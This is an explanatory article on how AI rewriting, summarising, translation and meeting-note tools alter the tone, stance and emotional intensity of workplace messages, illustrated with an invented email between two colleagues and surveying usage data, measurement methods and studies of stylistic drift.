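# How AI writing, summarising, translation and meeting tools change the tone of workplace messages

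## What does it mean for an AI tool to distort the tone of a message?

An AI intermediary is a tool that drafts, alters, condenses or translates messages between a sender and a recipient. Most of the newer ones run on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. People use them at work to rewrite emails, summarise long threads, translate for colleagues abroad and take notes in meetings. Each of these uses can change a message's tone, meaning what it conveys about the sender's attitude, even when every fact stays the same.

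An invented example shows how. Dana, who closes the monthly accounts at a company in Leeds, writes to Markus, a colleague in the Munich office:

> Markus, the March figures are late again. This is the third time. I need them by noon on Thursday, because I can't close the books without them. I think the problem may be the handover from the regional offices, but you need to sort it out.

Before sending it, Dana pastes the note into a rewriting tool and asks for something more professional. She might get this back:

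> Hi Markus, I hope you're having a good week! I just wanted to follow up on the March figures, which are late for the third time. Could you possibly send them by noon on Thursday? I can't close the books without them. I think the handover from the regional offices may be the problem, and it would be wonderful if you could look into it. Thanks so much!

Everything in the new version is true, and it still includes the lateness, the count, the deadline, the reason and the suspected cause. But Markus could easily take it for a routine reminder from someone who isn't much bothered, and deal with the two angrier emails in his inbox first.

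Or Dana sends her original, and Markus reads only the summary that his email program puts above it: "March figures late (third time). Needed by noon Thursday to close the books. Likely cause: regional handover. Action: Markus to resolve." The facts are again more or less right, but the irritation is gone, and Dana's guess about the cause sounds slightly more certain, because "likely" is stronger than her "I think the problem may be".

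A German translation of the note has to use either the familiar "you" (*du*) or the formal one (*Sie*), a choice English doesn't require. If Dana and Markus have been on *du* terms for years, a sudden *Sie* will sound like the start of disciplinary action. Even "again" can be translated as *wieder*, which only means that something has happened before, or as *schon wieder*, which also expresses exasperation.

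### The parts of tone

A tool can change one part of tone without changing the others, so each part needs its own name. Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is. Dana's note is mildly negative, while the rewrite, with its good wishes and thanks, is positive.

Politeness is wording that protects the recipient's standing and freedom to refuse, such as indirect requests and thanks. The idea draws heavily on *Politeness*, by the linguists Brown and Levinson (1987), which bases its theory on "face", a person's public self-image. Face includes the wish to be liked and what teaching notes from HEC Paris (2023) call the wish to be free of imposition. Requests and commands threaten that freedom. The reference publisher EBSCO explains that speakers can reduce the threat by asking indirectly or turning a command into a question, as when "I need them" became "Could you possibly send them". Politeness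 often accompanies positive sentiment, but a rejection letter can be polite and entirely negative, and old colleagues can insult each other with affection.

Stance is the sender's position on a matter and how strongly the sender holds it. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, treat it as an attitude towards a particular proposition and record it on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A message can therefore lose its original stance without changing sides, for example by moving from "agree strongly" to "agree". Their propositions come from debating topics such as fuel tax, and few office emails argue for a single proposition so clearly, but the definition fits Dana's case well enough. Her position is that Markus is responsible for fixing the delay. "You need to sort it out" states this directly, while "It would be wonderful if you could look into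 it" could let him think he has a choice.

Intensity is the strength of the feeling or claim a message expresses. Much of the intensity in Dana's note comes from one short sentence, "This is the third time", and the rewrite weakens it by moving the same fact into a subordinate clause. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Dana uses two, "I think" and "may". Register is the level of formality, including honorific forms in languages that have them. German marks it openly with *du* and *Sie*, while English tends to mark it through vocabulary, as when "sort it out" becomes "resolve".

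### Changes the sender wanted, and changes the sender did not

None of this makes the rewrite bad. Dana asked for something more professional, as many people do. Daniel Angus, a professor of communication at Queensland University of Technology, describes workers using AI to soften blunt requests, adjust their tone and expand replies that might look too brief. He says people use email to maintain relationships as much as to share information. These workers use AI because they want to change the tone.

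So "tone change" has to be a neutral term for any difference in tone between what went into the tool and what came out, wanted or not. Tone distortion is a tone change that the sender did not intend. The same output may or may not be a distortion, depending on the sender's intent. The cheerful version serves Dana if she mainly wanted to keep the peace, but fails her if she wanted Markus to understand that her patience had run out.

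A factual error is easier to identify than a distortion of tone. If the tool had moved the deadline to Friday, anyone could find the mistake by comparing the two versions, without knowing anything about Dana. To tell whether the tool distorted her tone, a reader has to know what she meant, and her draft is only partial evidence of that. She may have written it while angry and been relieved to see it toned down.

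Her request does not settle the matter either, because "more professional" is a vague instruction. Dana may have wanted the tool to soften her wording without making the problem sound minor. She did press send, which implies some consent, but busy people skim. A change that the sender asked for can therefore still distort the message, and how much weight her approval deserves depends on what one thinks fidelity to intent requires.

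Tone and fact are also harder to separate than they appear in the example. If the summary had read "Cause: regional handover", Markus would have thought Dana knew the cause, when she had only guessed it. Dropping her hedge changes the tone by making her seem more certain, but it also misreports what she claimed. The misreporting is what matters to someone deciding whether to reorganise the regional offices.

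### Where a tool can act

In 2020, before ChatGPT appeared, *AI-Mediated Communication* by Hancock, Naaman and Levy applied that term to communication between people in which software "operates on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve a communicative or personal goal. The definition excludes conversations with assistants such as Siri, which represent no other person, and algorithms that rank a news feed or filter email, which support human communication only indirectly.

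This scheme classifies tools by how much of a message they change (from a spelling correction to a whole new text), how far they act without the sender's supervision, what impression they are meant to create, and whether they serve the sender or the receiver. Who gets a chance to notice a distortion depends largely on whom the tool serves.

Rewriting tools and suggested replies act on the sender's side, so Dana sees the text before it is sent and can catch a problem if she reads carefully. Suggested replies, which Gmail calls "smart replies", are short ready-made answers that a user clicks instead of typing. They were common well before language models could write a decent email. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* that they made up 12% of all messages sent through Gmail as of 2017, and that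 such replies tend to express more positive emotion than normal conversation does. Hancock and colleagues give the example "sounds great!". Someone who has doubts about a plan but clicks that reply sounds more enthusiastic than she is, even though she chose the words herself.

Summarising tools work on the receiver's side. Markus sees the summary and Dana doesn't, so she can't object to it. In 2020, Hancock and colleagues described most tools as sender-oriented and predicted that receivers would start using them too. The features of current office software show that this prediction was right.

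Changes in tone are hardest to check when a tool translates messages between two people. If Dana reads no German and Markus reads little English, neither can compare the original with the translation, so each has to rely on the tool to convey the other's tone.

Meeting notes affect a whole group. Suppose Dana raises the late figures on a call with eight people. A note-taking tool turns her complaint, Markus's explanation and the awkward pause that followed into a paragraph or two, which everyone on the call, and some people who weren't, may later treat as the record. The 2020 definition is a little hard to apply here. One person switched the tool on, but the notes restate what all eight said, so it is hard to say on whose behalf the tool operates.

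These arrangements can also combine. Liu and colleagues describe a now common situation, where one model helps the sender write an argument and another helps the receiver digest it. The sender can approve her own tool's text and still have no say over what the receiver reads.

### What the products offer and who uses them

All four kinds of tool are on sale, and several come with software that offices already pay for. Guidance that the University of Iowa (2026) issued to its staff in July describes one widely used suite. Microsoft 365 Copilot can summarise emails, documents and conversations in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. With the right licence, Teams also produces a meeting recap that lists the topics discussed and the action items. Copilot can then help with follow-up work in Outlook and Word. The university warns that such summaries "are not meeting minutes", that action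 items may miss context, and that somebody who attended should review important decisions. Gmail offers smart replies and Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence. Angus mentions newer tools that offer to manage an inbox entirely, which leaves the sender much less opportunity to look at a message before it goes.

People probably do a good deal of their rewriting in general chatbots rather than in these built-in features. In a survey of 3,362 public employees in ten countries, users named ChatGPT most often, ahead of Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*).

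Estimates of how many people use AI at work depend on what counts as use. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker, 53% of US employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year as of August 2026, but only 32% did so at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 45% of workers used it at least once a month that summer. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports May figures from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which show that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7% the previous November, and that it accounted for 6.3% of working hours. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) gives a figure of 51.8% for South Korean workers.

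Writing is the most common use of AI at work. Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports for Gallup that 51% of American workers who used AI in the second quarter of 2026 used it for writing and editing. Since 52% of employees used AI at all, that is roughly one employee in four. Frequent users were especially likely, compared with occasional users, to use AI to manage email and other communication.

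The public-sector survey comes closer to Dana's situation. Esnaashari and colleagues found that more than 70% of the generative AI users they surveyed used it for writing emails, and respondents in social welfare and housing reported high use for meeting minutes. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because the answers date from March 2025 and came from Prolific, an online panel whose members may be keener on technology than their colleagues. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents used generative AI, while 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI. This result seems more reliable because the gap is so wide. Many workers evidently started using generative AI on their own, so their employers can hardly know which messages have passed through an AI tool, and recipients know even less.

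Usage records are consistent with the surveys. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a large sample of conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT, up to July 2025, and found that writing was the most common work use. It made up 40% of work messages, and about two-thirds of the writing requests concerned existing text, according to a digest by Harvard's D3 Institute. Across private and work use, 10.6% of messages were for editing or critiquing text the user supplied and 4.5% were for translation, according to the newsletter forklightning. People ask the chatbot to work on existing text more often than they ask it to write from scratch, and existing text has an original tone that can be lost.

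These logs can miss the larger task behind a request. *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes research by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues, who asked American workers which of their job tasks they used generative AI for. Plain editing made up a much smaller share in their survey than in chat logs, because a request to tidy a paragraph is classified as editing in the logs, while the worker might count it as part of writing a research report. The workers' answers are better for studying productivity, but the logs may be better for studying tone, since tidying a paragraph may change its tone whatever the larger task was. Still, many of those paragraphs belong to reports and essays, and the logs don't show how many were sent to colleagues as messages.

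None of these sources counts messages received, which would be the most useful number. They also rely heavily on what users notice about themselves. Kemp (2026) reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, an article Gallup published in November, that frequent users said they spent less time on writing, while most saw no change in collaboration. Markus might have noticed a change, or formed a slightly different opinion of Dana without noticing one, but a survey that asks users like Dana about their own working day would miss both.

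## How can a change of tone be measured?

Anyone who compares Dana's note with its cheerful rewrite can tell that the tone has changed. To show that a tool does this regularly, and by how much, researchers need to measure tone numerically. They first have to decide whether to measure the text or its effect on a reader.

A text-side measure compares the wording before and after the tool is used. A receiver-side measure records what a reader infers about the sender from the delivered text. Two changes can score the same on the first measure and differently on the second. Suppose Dana ends every email to Markus with three exclamation marks, whatever her mood. If a tool deletes them, Markus loses no information about her mood. If she uses them only when she is angry, the same deletion removes the sign he relied on, yet the count of deleted characters is the same. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM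 Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, make this their main objection to judging tools by the text alone. More uniform wording may make senders easier or harder to read, and statistics about the wording can't show which.

Measuring the text is easier than asking readers, since it requires only the two versions of the message and some software. Researchers can treat scores from several of the instruments below as either a property of the text or a substitute for a reader's judgement.

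### Word lists

The simplest way to measure tone is with a list of words, each with a value. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program popular with psychologists, sorts words into categories such as positive emotion ("love", "nice") and negative emotion ("hurt", "ugly") and counts how many of each a text contains. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) points out that a sentiment score based on those categories rates exceptional food and okay food as equally good, because each description contains one positive word.

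VADER is a word list that scores how strongly positive or negative each word is. Its developers collected more than 9,000 candidate words, emoticons and slang terms, had ten people rate each from -4 to +4, and kept about 7,500 with clear enough ratings. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" -2.5. Five rules then adjust a text's total for things like negation and exclamation marks. On tweets, VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the average ratings of 20 people (1 would be perfect agreement), about as high as a single human rater achieved.

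That is impressive for such a simple method, but people tend to express their feelings openly in tweets. Dana's irritation is mostly in "again" and "This is the third time", and none of those words is negative by itself. VADER would score the cheerful rewrite as more positive because of "good", "wonderful" and "thanks". It would have much more trouble detecting the change of tone in the summary, which removed irritation that VADER's word list had hardly detected. The summary might even score as slightly more positive because it leaves out the word "problem", although Dana used that word to guess at a cause, not to complain.

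Programs based on word lists always give the same text the same score. Hunter and Grant call this replicability the main attraction of such programs in *Is LIWC reliable efficient and effective*, but note that the programs draw meaning only from counts of word forms.

### Classifiers

A classifier is software that learns from examples. People label several thousand texts, and the software finds patterns of wording that predict the labels. For politeness, the usual examples come from the Stanford politeness corpus of 2013, a collection of requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which human annotators rated for politeness. Volunteers asking each other to fix an article are more like Dana and Markus than people on Twitter are, although the volunteers don't answer to a line manager.

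Politeness is hard to predict. When Chen and Chen trained a classifier on this corpus, its scores for unedited requests had a correlation of only 0.575 with the annotators' ratings. The same method reached 0.83 for toxicity in online comments. A politeness classifier can therefore be useful for estimating the average politeness of a thousand emails, but its score for a single email is unreliable.

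A single politeness score also mixes two kinds of behaviour. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) separates wording that builds rapport, such as compliments, from wording that reduces imposition, such as hedges and indirect requests. It found that language models rely heavily on the second kind even where people would use the first. If a tool replaced Dana's usual teasing with "I was wondering whether you might possibly", her politeness score could stay the same even if the change made Markus worry that he had done something wrong.

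Stance detection also uses classifiers, which take a text and a proposition and typically return "for", "against" or "neither". Three labels are too coarse to show agreement weakening, so the five-point scale that Liu and colleagues use is an improvement. Somebody also has to write down the proposition first, which is awkward for office emails that don't argue for a single one.

Most of these classifiers learned from human writing, which creates a more general difficulty. In a request from 2013, "I hope you're having a good week!" may well have signalled a friendly writer. A classifier that learned this will score every rewritten message as friendly, whereas Markus, after a few months of such openings, may skip them and look for the deadline. The classifier would then overstate the distortion he experiences. Chen and Chen deal with this by training a second classifier on text that a tool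 has rewritten to read better. Any of the original tone that this classifier can recover was still in the message for a reader used to the style. The rest has probably gone, although a more capable reader might still find some of it.

### Distances between sentence embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *a* and *b* are the lists for the original and the edited version, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

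cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) applied an embedding model to essays before and after editing, then reduced the lists to two dimensions so that each edit became an arrow on a map. The direction of the arrows is more informative than their length. If edits to dozens of different essays all point the same way, the tool is moving everyone towards one style or position rather than only fixing each writer's particular mistakes.

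The distance between two embeddings isn't enough to identify what has changed. Moving Dana's deadline to Friday would increase it, and so would softening "I need them". Embeddings also strongly reflect subject matter, so two notes about late March figures will probably be close together even if their tone differs. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that Dana's tone was preserved.

### Language models as judges

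An LLM judge is a language model that scores texts in place of human raters. It is the most flexible of these instruments because a researcher can ask it how annoyed the writer sounds, and a good model may well detect the annoyance in "This is the third time".

Its scores can be unstable, though. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis*, asked GPT-4o 100 times to rate the same restaurant review from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. Setting the model's randomness to zero raised the share of the most common answer, 0.4, from 63% to 71%, but the range stayed the same. Newer models may be steadier, and averaging many answers is an easy remedy with any model.

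Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. When the same researchers asked another model, Mixtral, for a number in one prompt and a label in another, it gave fairly high scores to some reviews that it labelled negative, so the wording of the question changed the measurement.

In studies of AI editing, the most worrying systematic error would be a judge's bias towards the kind of prose that language models write. A judge with this bias would score polished emails as warmer or more considerate than human readers find them. The risk is greatest when the same model both rewrites and judges the messages. Chen and Chen's judge was also one of the rewriting tools they were testing, so they report its main results for text rewritten by a different company's model. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, since models from different companies may share the bias. Researchers can check for it by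 having people rate a sample of human-written and AI-edited messages and seeing whether the judge's errors favour the AI-edited ones.

### Human raters

So human raters are still needed, and their answers depend heavily on what researchers ask. Zhao and Hawkins showed 156 people pairs of replies, one from a human and one from a language model, and the raters preferred the model's reply in 66% of trials. Such preferences don't measure how faithfully a message conveys what its sender means. Markus would surely prefer the cheerful version of Dana's email to the original, even if it hid what she meant. A study of tone change has to ask raters what the sender feels or wants, rather than which message they like better.

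Raters also lack the recipient's knowledge. *I get u* (Pollmann and Roos, 2025) describes earlier research by Sillars and Zorn, who asked people for a work email they had experienced as negative. Recipients rated these emails 5.09 on average on a seven-point scale of negativity, while outside observers rated them 4.5. One email, which told all staff that they would have to work at least two Sundays a month, seems fairly harmless to a reader who doesn't know that the recipient went to church on Sundays.

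Raters also don't know what the sender meant. Chen and Chen treat the annotators' ratings of the original message as the sender's true state, and most research on existing collections of text has to do something similar, because nobody asked the writers at the time. This is defensible for toxic comments, where the public's reading matters most, but it works less well for a note like Dana's. If annotators read her original as neutral, a tool that made it truly neutral would appear to preserve her intended tone perfectly.

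### When the average stays the same

Even perfectly accurate sentiment scores can mislead if a researcher summarises them badly. Suppose Dana writes five emails that score -0.8 (a furious complaint), -0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 (heartfelt thanks). After a tool rewrites them, they score -0.2, -0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is 0 both times, so a researcher who compared only the averages would miss that the tool had made four of the five emails more neutral.

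The tool has multiplied every score by a quarter. The mean is 0 before and after, so a test of means shows no change. The emails also keep the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, and the ordinary correlation is 1 because the scores have only been scaled. But the range has shrunk from 1.6 to 0.4, and Dana's furious complaint now sounds milder than her mild grumble did before. If Markus starts to worry at about -0.5, he would have worried about one of the original emails but won't worry about any of the new ones.

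A researcher can detect this in several ways. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls from 0.57 to 0.14. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is 0.36. Plotting the new scores against the old ones gives a line with a slope of 0.25, so two emails that were a point apart are now a quarter of a point apart. Chen and Chen measure the slope separately at each end of the scale, since a tool may flatten the tone of hostile messages and leave friendly ones unchanged.

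An unstable LLM judge can pull the slope below 1 even when the text hasn't changed. If it happens to score an email too low the first time, its next score will probably be higher. Scoring the unedited emails twice shows how much of the apparent flattening comes from the judge. Instability would also affect the ranks, because a judge whose answers vary as much as GPT-4o's did could easily put emails in the wrong order when they are only 0.1 apart.

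### What to compare the tool with

Any edit changes a text, so a tool's effect means little without a comparison, most naturally with the edit a person would have made. Abdulhai and colleagues made this comparison using essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The students received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers then gave the same drafts and comments to three language models and compared each AI revision with the student's own.

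Dana could do the equivalent by leaving her note for an hour and then rereading it. She might well delete "This is the third time" herself, and it would then be unfair to count its removal as damage done by the tool. However, revising an essay in response to an expert's comments is a bigger job than tidying an email, so the method applies to workplace messages better than the results do.

Another comparison separates the effect of rewording a message from the effect of trying to improve it. Chen and Chen used translation software to turn each message into German and back into English, which changes many of the words without any instruction to improve them. Back-translation altered 21% of the text and preserved between 89% and 100% of the attitudes they measured. If a polishing tool changes about as much of the text but loses far more of those attitudes, rewording alone can't explain the loss.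 The control isn't perfectly neutral, because translation software has its own stylistic tendencies, but it is cheap and would work just as well on office email.

### How often people misread each other without AI

Some recipients would have misunderstood the sender even without an AI tool. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reported five experiments suggesting that people overestimate how well they communicate by email. In one, according to Pollmann and Roos, participants emailed five jokes to another participant and greatly overestimated how funny the recipient would find them. Kruger and colleagues argue that senders "hear" their intended tone in the words and find it hard to imagine reading them without it.

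Three later experiments, published by Riordan and Trichtinger in 2017, had broadly similar results. Writers expected friends to read their messages more accurately than strangers would, but the friends did no better, according to a summary by the Institute for PR. Readers also thought the messages contained more emotion than the writers had intended.

Holtgraves (2022), in *Implicit communication of emotions via written text messages*, asked American students to write texts conveying 22 emotions without naming them. Other students, who were told the situation, then chose the emotion from a list. They were right half the time, compared with about 5% for guessing, and 91% of their wrong answers still correctly identified the emotion as positive or negative. The senders' confidence was unrelated to their success. This weakens the case for relying on Dana's approval of a rewrite, because she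 already knows what she meant when she reads it.

Pollmann and Roos, whose study is the closest to ordinary office life, were more optimistic and concluded that people interpret tone correctly. They asked people to find a real email from work or school, rate how positive it had seemed on a nine-point scale, and pass a short survey to the sender. In the 61 cases where the sender replied, the intended rating averaged 6.92 and the perceived rating averaged 7.07.

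But equal averages can hide disagreement about individual emails, as they hid the change in Dana's five. The correlation between senders' and recipients' ratings was only 0.38, which, given the spread of the ratings, implies that roughly one pair in three disagreed by two points or more. The sample also leans towards pleasant emails. The average rating from all 361 recipients was 6.62, compared with 7.07 for emails whose senders replied, which suggests that people in awkward exchanges were less likely to send the survey or to answer it. Senders also had to remember what they had intended, typically several days later.

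These studies suggest that readers usually know whether a message is friendly, agree only loosely with the sender about how friendly it is, and often mistake the sender's specific emotion. The right baseline therefore depends on which of these judgments a study measures. If recipients can name the sender's emotion in only half of a set of AI-edited emails, the tool may have done no harm, and researchers can find out only by showing the unedited emails to similar readers.

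## What do rewriting tools do to the tone of a message?

The workplace evidence closest to Dana's situation comes from HR Simulator, a game described in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Players work in the human resources department of a fictional company and write emails to deal with awkward situations. They have to refuse a new engineer the private office he wants, get two feuding marketing colleagues to cooperate, and persuade a new father to come into the office although the company had promised him remote work. They also have to find out why a senior engineer is unhappy with his younger teammates, and prompt a young man who has lost his job to reflect on his mistakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays the recipients and judges whether each email has achieved its goal.

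The researchers analysed more than 600 emails written by people and by language models. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored them for empathy and formality, and its scores agreed well with those of human annotators. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while the people's varied much more. When a model rewrote a person's email, it moved the email towards this style, and the emails that started furthest from it changed the most. A blunt note like Dana's would probably change more than one that was already courteous.

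These changes are hard to call distortions, though. In the private-office scenario, the player's boss asks for a "warm, professional email", so a tool that adds warmth and formality is doing what the boss asked. The players also had no history with the invented engineer, so they had no settled attitude towards him for a tool to misrepresent. Some did become annoyed with the game itself, and their annoyance showed in the curt emails they wrote after failing repeatedly.

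People passed 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2, the best models at the game. Weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well as people, at 22% and 28%. The best emails were often ones a person drafted and a model rewrote. In the private-office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 40% of the time when they wrote alone and nearly 100% when they rewrote human drafts. Stronger models usually gained less from rewriting human drafts.

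All of these verdicts come from GPT-4o, and no real recipient read the emails. GPT-4o's own emails passed only 22% of the time, slightly less often than people's, so a simple bias towards its own prose can't explain the results. Length doesn't explain them either, since GPT-4o still mostly preferred the models' emails after the researchers controlled for length. The bigger problem is the standard for passing. The simulated engineer is instructed to accept a refusal that comes with good reasons, and the judge is instructed to give more weight to whether the email convinces him than to what he actually thinks. A real new employee might accept the decision but privately conclude that HR was insincere, which the pass rate wouldn't measure.

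Nguyen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o preferred a mixture of human and AI writing because the human drafts were too blunt and the models' own emails too delicate. Their results fit this explanation only roughly. On their seven-point scale of tact, the emails about the private office that GPT-4o liked best scored between 3.17 and 3.83. Emails written by people averaged 3.04 and those written by Claude averaged 4.28. Claude's rewrites of human drafts came closest to the preferred range, but their average of 3.89 was still just above it.

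The researchers then compared ten models as judges. Larger models agreed with each other more than smaller ones did about which emails should pass, and the most capable pairs reached about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Smaller models tended to rate direct emails higher, while larger ones tended to rate subtle emails higher. For example, smaller models favoured emails that reminded the engineer how much more he would earn than in his old job, but larger models marked them down.

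Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may be developing shared norms that differ from people's. That is possible, but the larger models, like the researchers, judged the salary reminder tactless. Shared norms could matter even if they are good. If companies let such models sort and rank incoming mail, senders will have a reason to write in the style the models rank highly, regardless of what their colleagues prefer.

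### Do writers keep their opinions?

A rewriting tool can make an email warmer and more formal without changing the sender's position. To see whether positions change too, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it lightly or not at all, and 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

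The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase. If 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, for example, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to use it, so this comparison wasn't randomised. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness might well have been more inclined to let the model write the essay, and a neutral essay would then represent their views quite accurately.

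Comparing everyone who had access to the model with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. Random assignment should have put similar proportions of undecided people in both groups. If the model had no effect on anyone's position and undecided people simply used it more, the light users would be more opinionated than the control group, but the 55 people with access would together look much like the 45 without it. If instead the model made heavy users neutral and left light users unaffected, the share of neutral essays among all 55 would be about 34% higher than in the control group. That is half the headline figure, and a trial of this size could easily fail to detect it. The 68.9% therefore justifies further investigation but is not a good estimate of the tool's effect.

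Compared with the control group, the heavy users also described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them. Self-selection affects this comparison too. Still, it suggests that judging a rewriting tool by user satisfaction can be misleading.

A worker who gives a chatbot three bullet points and sends whatever comes back resembles these heavy users, but Dana doesn't, because she wrote a complete note first. The 86 student essays about self-driving cars are more relevant to her case. Self-selection can't affect them because the researchers gave every draft to the same three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku).

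The students made small revisions that changed their essays in many different directions. The models made larger changes, all moving the essays in much the same direction, towards a style and content that none of the human essays had. The researchers compared word frequencies before and after editing on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no words in common). The students' revisions typically scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the meaning least, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

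The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, whereas the students changed the proportion of any part of speech by less than about 5%. Losing pronouns could matter more in an office email than in an essay. If Markus reads "I need them by noon", he knows that a particular person is waiting for him. "The figures are required by noon" sounds like a company rule, and he may feel less bad about breaking it.

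### Asking for a smaller edit

Even when Abdulhai and colleagues told the models to make only necessary corrections, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%.

They also asked for corrections to grammar alone. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's version changed more than the grammar. It gave the reason as "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is an argument for the cars, and dropped the "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, but added that this would change once the cars could be introduced efficiently.

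The instruction was somewhat broader than it sounds, because the models also received the expert's comments on each draft. Some comments concerned claims and evidence, so a model might reasonably have changed the argument in response. But the comments don't seem to have caused the general drift, since the emotional vocabulary changed even more when the researchers left them out.

Newer models behave similarly. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He asked each model to revise every story three times, once to improve it while keeping its meaning, once to improve it while keeping the author's voice and emotional tone, and once simply to rewrite it. This produced 2,700 new versions. He then measured 13 features of style, such as contractions, commas and word length.

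When asked to improve stories, all three models changed each of the 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, words became longer, and commas rose from about eight to 13 per story. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking for a "rewrite" produced slightly larger changes than asking the models to "improve" the story, so the word "improve" can't be the cause.

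Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. The instruction worked best on things the models tend to add, more than halving the effect on emotional vocabulary, and worst on some of the things they tend to remove, such as first-person pronouns. A writer who gives this instruction may see that the gushing language is gone and assume that the rest of her style is intact.

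People have more reason to sound like themselves in a personal story, such as one about a break-up, than in a request for monthly accounts, but some of van Nuenen's other results seem quite relevant to office email. The rewrites used fewer causal words such as "because" and more abstract nouns. Dana's reason, "because I can't close the books without them", makes her deadline believable. "To ensure a smooth closing process" would give Markus much less reason to hurry.

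### More emotional words and weaker feelings

Studies of emotion in rewritten text appear to contradict each other. In the student essays, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, counted using a word list that links English words to emotions. Van Nuenen used the same list and found 14% more emotional words in the rewritten stories. But when Yifei Wang and colleagues at Warwick Business School had a model paraphrase 50,000 tweets about climate change, its versions were less emotional than the originals.

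Maddox (2026) describes the Warwick study in *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* The tweets dated from 2019 to 2021, before many people wrote with AI. When an AI model rewrote them, strongly positive tweets became less positive and strongly negative ones less negative. The negative tweets changed somewhat more, so the average sentiment became slightly more positive. Telling the model to preserve the sentiment or to focus on grammar didn't eliminate the effect. The researchers found the same softening in thousands of product reviews.

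According to Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment*, the researchers used VADER to measure sentiment in an earlier version of the study. Some of the softening could come from the scoring, as it could with an unstable LLM judge, because a tweet with one unusually strong word tends to score closer to the middle once the wording changes. But if this were the only cause, the overall spread should stay about the same, because new wording would also give some mild tweets more extreme scores by chance. Ashkan Eshghi, one of the researchers, reports that the variation in sentiment fell, so at least some of the softening seems to be real.

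Part of the contradiction comes from what the studies counted. Suppose Markus asks whether the figures can wait until Monday, and Dana's draft reply is "No. I'm not waiting until Monday." A rewriting tool might produce this:

> I truly appreciate your hard work on this, and I understand the pressure you are under. I am concerned, however, that waiting until Monday could create difficulties.

The new version would score higher on a count of emotional words, both positive ("appreciate") and negative ("concerned" and "difficulties"). VADER might still rate the message close to neutral, because the positive and negative words partly offset each other. Dana's stance has almost disappeared, since Markus could read the reply and still think Monday was open to discussion. The same edit can make a message more emotional in vocabulary, more neutral in overall sentiment and weaker in stance.

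Some of the rise in the share of emotional words may also come from a fall in the share of small grammatical words, such as "the" and "of". Van Nuenen's models reduced that share by 8.4%. If grammatical words make up about half of an ordinary text, the share of all other words, including emotional ones, would rise by about 8% even if the writer sounded no more emotional than before. That could account for around half of the increase he found, but not for the much larger increases in the student essays.

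The original texts also differed in tone, since many tweets about climate change are furious and student essays are often rather dry. A tool that moves everything towards the same moderately warm, formal style would calm the tweets and add feeling to the essays. Contractions in van Nuenen's stories followed this pattern, falling most in transcripts of speech and rising slightly in written recollections that were already formal. In an office, such a tool would take the anger out of a complaint and add good wishes to a two-line request for a room booking, making the two senders' feelings seem more similar than they are.

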